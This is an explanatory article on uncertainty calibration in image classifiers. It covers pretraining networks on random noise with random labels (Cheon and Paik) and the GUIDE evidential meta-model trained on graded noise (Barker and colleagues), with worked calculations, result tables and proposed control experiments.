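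Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, train a network on noise first so that its confidence will later match its accuracy. According to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from their university, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. The details here are those of the 2024 preprint. The method has three steps:

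1. The program gives a new network random weights, as usual.
2. It trains the network on Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each image gets a random class label, and every training step uses new images and new labels.
3. It stops using noise and trains the network on labelled photographs in the ordinary way.

In earlier work with a colleague, Cheon and Paik proposed pretraining on noise to make learning faster and more robust. The idea comes from neuroscience. Neurons in the developing visual system fire spontaneously before birth, and this activity shapes their connections before the eyes receive any input.

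Random labels train the network to spread its probability evenly. Suppose it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and a noise image happens to have the label "frog". With cross-entropy, the gradient is −0.9 on the score for "frog" and 0.1 on each of the others, so training raises "frog" a little. The next image is just as likely to have any other label, and over many images these changes cancel out. If the output is uneven, they don't cancel. The average gradient on the score of class k is then pₖ − 1/K, the same as for uniform cross-entropy. (The preprint names cross-entropy as the loss for a small two-class example, but for the image classifiers it mentions only a distance between output and label. Squared distance would also be lowest at an even split.)

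The labels must be new at every step. If the program reused a fixed set of noise images with fixed labels, a large network could memorise them and become confident about each one. With new labels, no prediction does better on average than giving every class equal probability.

### Why untrained networks favour a class

An untrained network is about 10% accurate on ten classes, but its confidence is higher. The usual initialisation draws weights from a bell curve whose width keeps signals about equally strong from layer to layer. In Cheon and Paik's networks, each class score is a weighted sum of 256 numbers. The weights have a variance of 2/256, and the numbers have a mean square of about 0.5 after rescaling and a ReLU. The scores therefore have a variance of about 256 × 2/256 × 0.5 = 1.

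The highest of ten random scores with a standard deviation of 1 is typically about 1.5. The softmax then gives the top class a probability of roughly 0.32, about three times the network's accuracy.

Untrained networks also tend to favour the same class for many different inputs. This is partly because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero, and the random weights turn that average into a fixed advantage for some classes. When the inputs to the ReLU are normally distributed, this fixed advantage accounts for 1/π, or about a third, of the variance in the scores.

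Cheon and Paik showed both effects in a tiny network with two inputs and two classes. Before training, the network was confident in some regions of the input square and unsure in others. After training on noise with random labels, its confidence was low and nearly uniform across the square.

### What warm-up achieved

For photographs, Cheon and Paik used fully connected networks, which lack the convolutional filters of most image classifiers. The networks had two to six layers, and the training sets contained 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

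Warm-up lowered the calibration error in every combination of depth and training-set size. With six layers and 4,000 photographs, ordinary networks were clearly overconfident, while the average confidence of warmed-up networks did not differ detectably from their accuracy (P = 0.43). Accuracy also improved. Deep networks trained on little data, which ordinary training leaves most overconfident, benefited most.

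The only natural OOD images were SVHN house numbers. Warmed-up networks had lower confidence on them and a higher AUROC than networks with ordinary initialisation. Cheon and Paik plot the AUROC values and give only a significance level in the text (P < 0.001). With ten networks of each kind, that level means the warmed-up network did better in at least 90 of the 100 possible pairings, but the gains could still be small.

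The preprint compares warm-up with ordinary initialisation only, so it doesn't show whether warm-up works better than CEDA or simple temperature scaling. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks are simple and their networks small, but are confident the results will carry over to larger models.

### Does warm-up avoid the easy cues?

In CEDA, the network can lower its loss with any cue that separates noise from photographs. During warm-up there are no photographs, so such a cue is useless. The network can instead lower the loss by shrinking the weights of its last layer, which makes the class scores more equal for every input.

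Cheon and Paik tested part of this account. After each pass of noise training, they measured confidence on CIFAR-10 and SVHN photographs, which the network had never seen. Confidence fell towards 10% on both, so low confidence on noise does extend to real images at this stage.

Once the main training starts, the network has to become confident on CIFAR-10 photographs, and nothing in the loss keeps its confidence low on other inputs. CEDA keeps confidence low at least on noise throughout training. After warm-up, confidence on house numbers stays low only if the main training happens not to raise it.

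SVHN is also a poor choice for testing whether warm-up avoids the problem, because smooth noise in CEDA helped on SVHN too. The preprint doesn't include the important test, CIFAR-100, where CEDA made almost no difference to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Another useful control would be a network whose last layer starts with all weights at zero, so that it initially gives every class the same probability for every input without any noise training. If it ended up as well calibrated as a warmed-up network, the even starting point would explain the benefit. If warm-up did better, noise training must also change the earlier layers in a useful way. A third network could warm up on photographs with random labels, which would show whether the noise itself matters.

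### Long training and large datasets

The benefit probably shrinks with longer training. The random scores of an untrained network differ by about 1, which matters while the learned differences are also small. With ten classes, raising the top score's lead from 1 to 2 raises confidence from 0.23 to 0.45, but raising it from 6 to 7 raises confidence only from 0.978 to 0.992. Cheon and Paik also used low learning rates, between 0.00001 and 0.0001, which may have helped preserve the effect of the starting point.

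Overconfidence can also develop late in training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. Calibration was best around pass 60 and then worsened, while accuracy improved only slightly. Photographs classified with low confidence at pass 60 gradually received almost as much confidence as the others.

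Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, on multiple-choice questions. That model started from trained weights, so its growing overconfidence can't be a direct result of random initialisation. Random initialisation may contribute to overconfidence in small networks trained on little data, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in every case.

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to keep a copy of the early network and penalise the final one for departing from its predictions. This restrains confidence throughout the main training, which noise warm-up cannot do. They did not test warm-up.

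Warm-up still helped with 32,000 photographs, but less than with small training sets. The preprint includes no runs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images or on ImageNet. There also seem to be no independent tests of warm-up on convolutional networks so far.

### A second model trained on graded noise

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, add noise training after the classifier is trained. Their method, GUIDE, keeps the classifier's weights fixed and trains a small second model that takes the outputs of several of the classifier's layers as input. The settings and results here come from the preprint, *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (2025).

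The second model outputs a number αₖ of at least 1 for each class. The probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of all these numbers and measures the total evidence. With ten classes, the probabilities are even whether every number is 1 or every number is 50, but S is 10 in the first case and 500 in the second. The model can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar image, with little evidence for any class, from an ambiguous one, with evidence for several.

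To make noisy copies, the program turns some pixels of a training image black or white. At level t, the share of pixels it replaces is

sₜ = 1 − exp(−γt), for t = 0, 1, …, T.

Pixels that matter most to the classifier's prediction are the most likely to be replaced. Each pixel has an importance weight between 0 and 1. If the average weight is 0.4 and the noise level is 0.2, a pixel with weight 1 has a 50% chance of being replaced, and one with weight 0.1 has a 5% chance.

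The target depends on both the noise level and how well the original classifier still recognises the image. If c is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class on the noisy copy, the target uncertainty is

uₜ = sₜ · (1 − c²/2).

The target divides a share uₜ evenly among all the classes and gives the remaining 1 − uₜ to the correct one. For MNIST, with T = 5 and γ = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

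| Level | Pixels replaced | Target for the correct digit if c = 1 | Target for the correct digit if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.68 | 0.36 |

With the default settings on CIFAR-10 (T = 10 and γ = 0.05), the program replaces at most 39% of the pixels, although Barker and colleagues describe the noisiest images as fully corrupted. The target for the correct class never falls below 0.65.

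Another term in the loss lowers the evidence on noisy images. It multiplies S/K by one minus the overlap between target and prediction. The overlap is the sum, over all classes, of the target probability times the predicted probability. For a clean image with a confident, correct prediction, the overlap is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the target for the correct class is 0.7, even a prediction identical to the target has an overlap of 0.5, so the penalty still pushes S down.

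Training moves gradually from clean to noisy images, so Barker and colleagues call it a curriculum. On MNIST, clean images make up about 28% of the first pass and none of the last.

### Results of the curriculum

The table compares GUIDE with the original classifier and with two versions of an older second model, EMM. One version trains only on clean images, while the other trains on GUIDE's noisy copies but without the graded targets or the extra penalty, so noisy images apparently keep their ordinary labels. The figures are AUROC scores averaged over ten runs.

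| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Original classifier | EMM, clean images | EMM, noisy copies | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.842 | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.949 |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.883 | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.967 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters and digits | 0.855 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.560 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.556 | 0.716 |
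| Flowers | Weeds | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.660 | 0.816 |

GUIDE shows the same pattern as CEDA. It helps when the known classes are digits, and it helps a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers but makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR-10 tests used different network designs, so the contrast isn't exact. The gain on house numbers is also uncertain, because GUIDE's 95% confidence interval (0.830 to 0.958) overlaps with the original classifier's (0.785 to 0.854).

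GUIDE also achieved an AUROC of at least 0.96 in detecting MNIST images with random black and white pixels. This is weak evidence that the method generalises, since its training images contain the same kind of noise.

### Graded targets and a single "unsure" target

The noisy photographs that failed as outliers for Hendrycks and colleagues all had the same target, an even split, however much noise they contained.

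A graded target removes the sharp boundary between clean and slightly noisy copies. It also keeps the correct answer, as the regression targets of Hafner and colleagues do.

Grading doesn't eliminate the shortcut, because a model could still estimate the noise level by counting isolated black and white pixels. But the exact target also depends on c, so the count alone isn't enough to predict it. At the highest MNIST noise level, the target for the correct digit ranges from 0.36 to 0.68, depending on how well the classifier still recognises the digit. To predict where the target falls in that range, the second model needs information about the digit itself.

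AUROC fell in all six tests when EMM was trained with noisy copies, which shows that noise alone doesn't help. Training on these copies with ordinary labels teaches a model to stay confident when an image is damaged. However, GUIDE also differs from this version of EMM in its loss and choice of layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded target.

The number of levels, T, seems to matter little. With T set to 2, 5, 10 and 20 on MNIST, the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST stayed between 0.945 and 0.952. If γ stayed at its default of 0.25, the highest share of replaced pixels rose from 39% at T = 2 to 99% at T = 20, so strong noise wasn't necessary either.

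Barker and colleagues did not test using the same "unsure" target for every noisy copy. Researchers could test this by changing each noisy copy's target to an even split while keeping GUIDE's images, layers and loss. If the AUROC on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST stayed the same, graded targets would be unnecessary. If it fell, that would suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues' noisy photographs failed at least partly because of their target.
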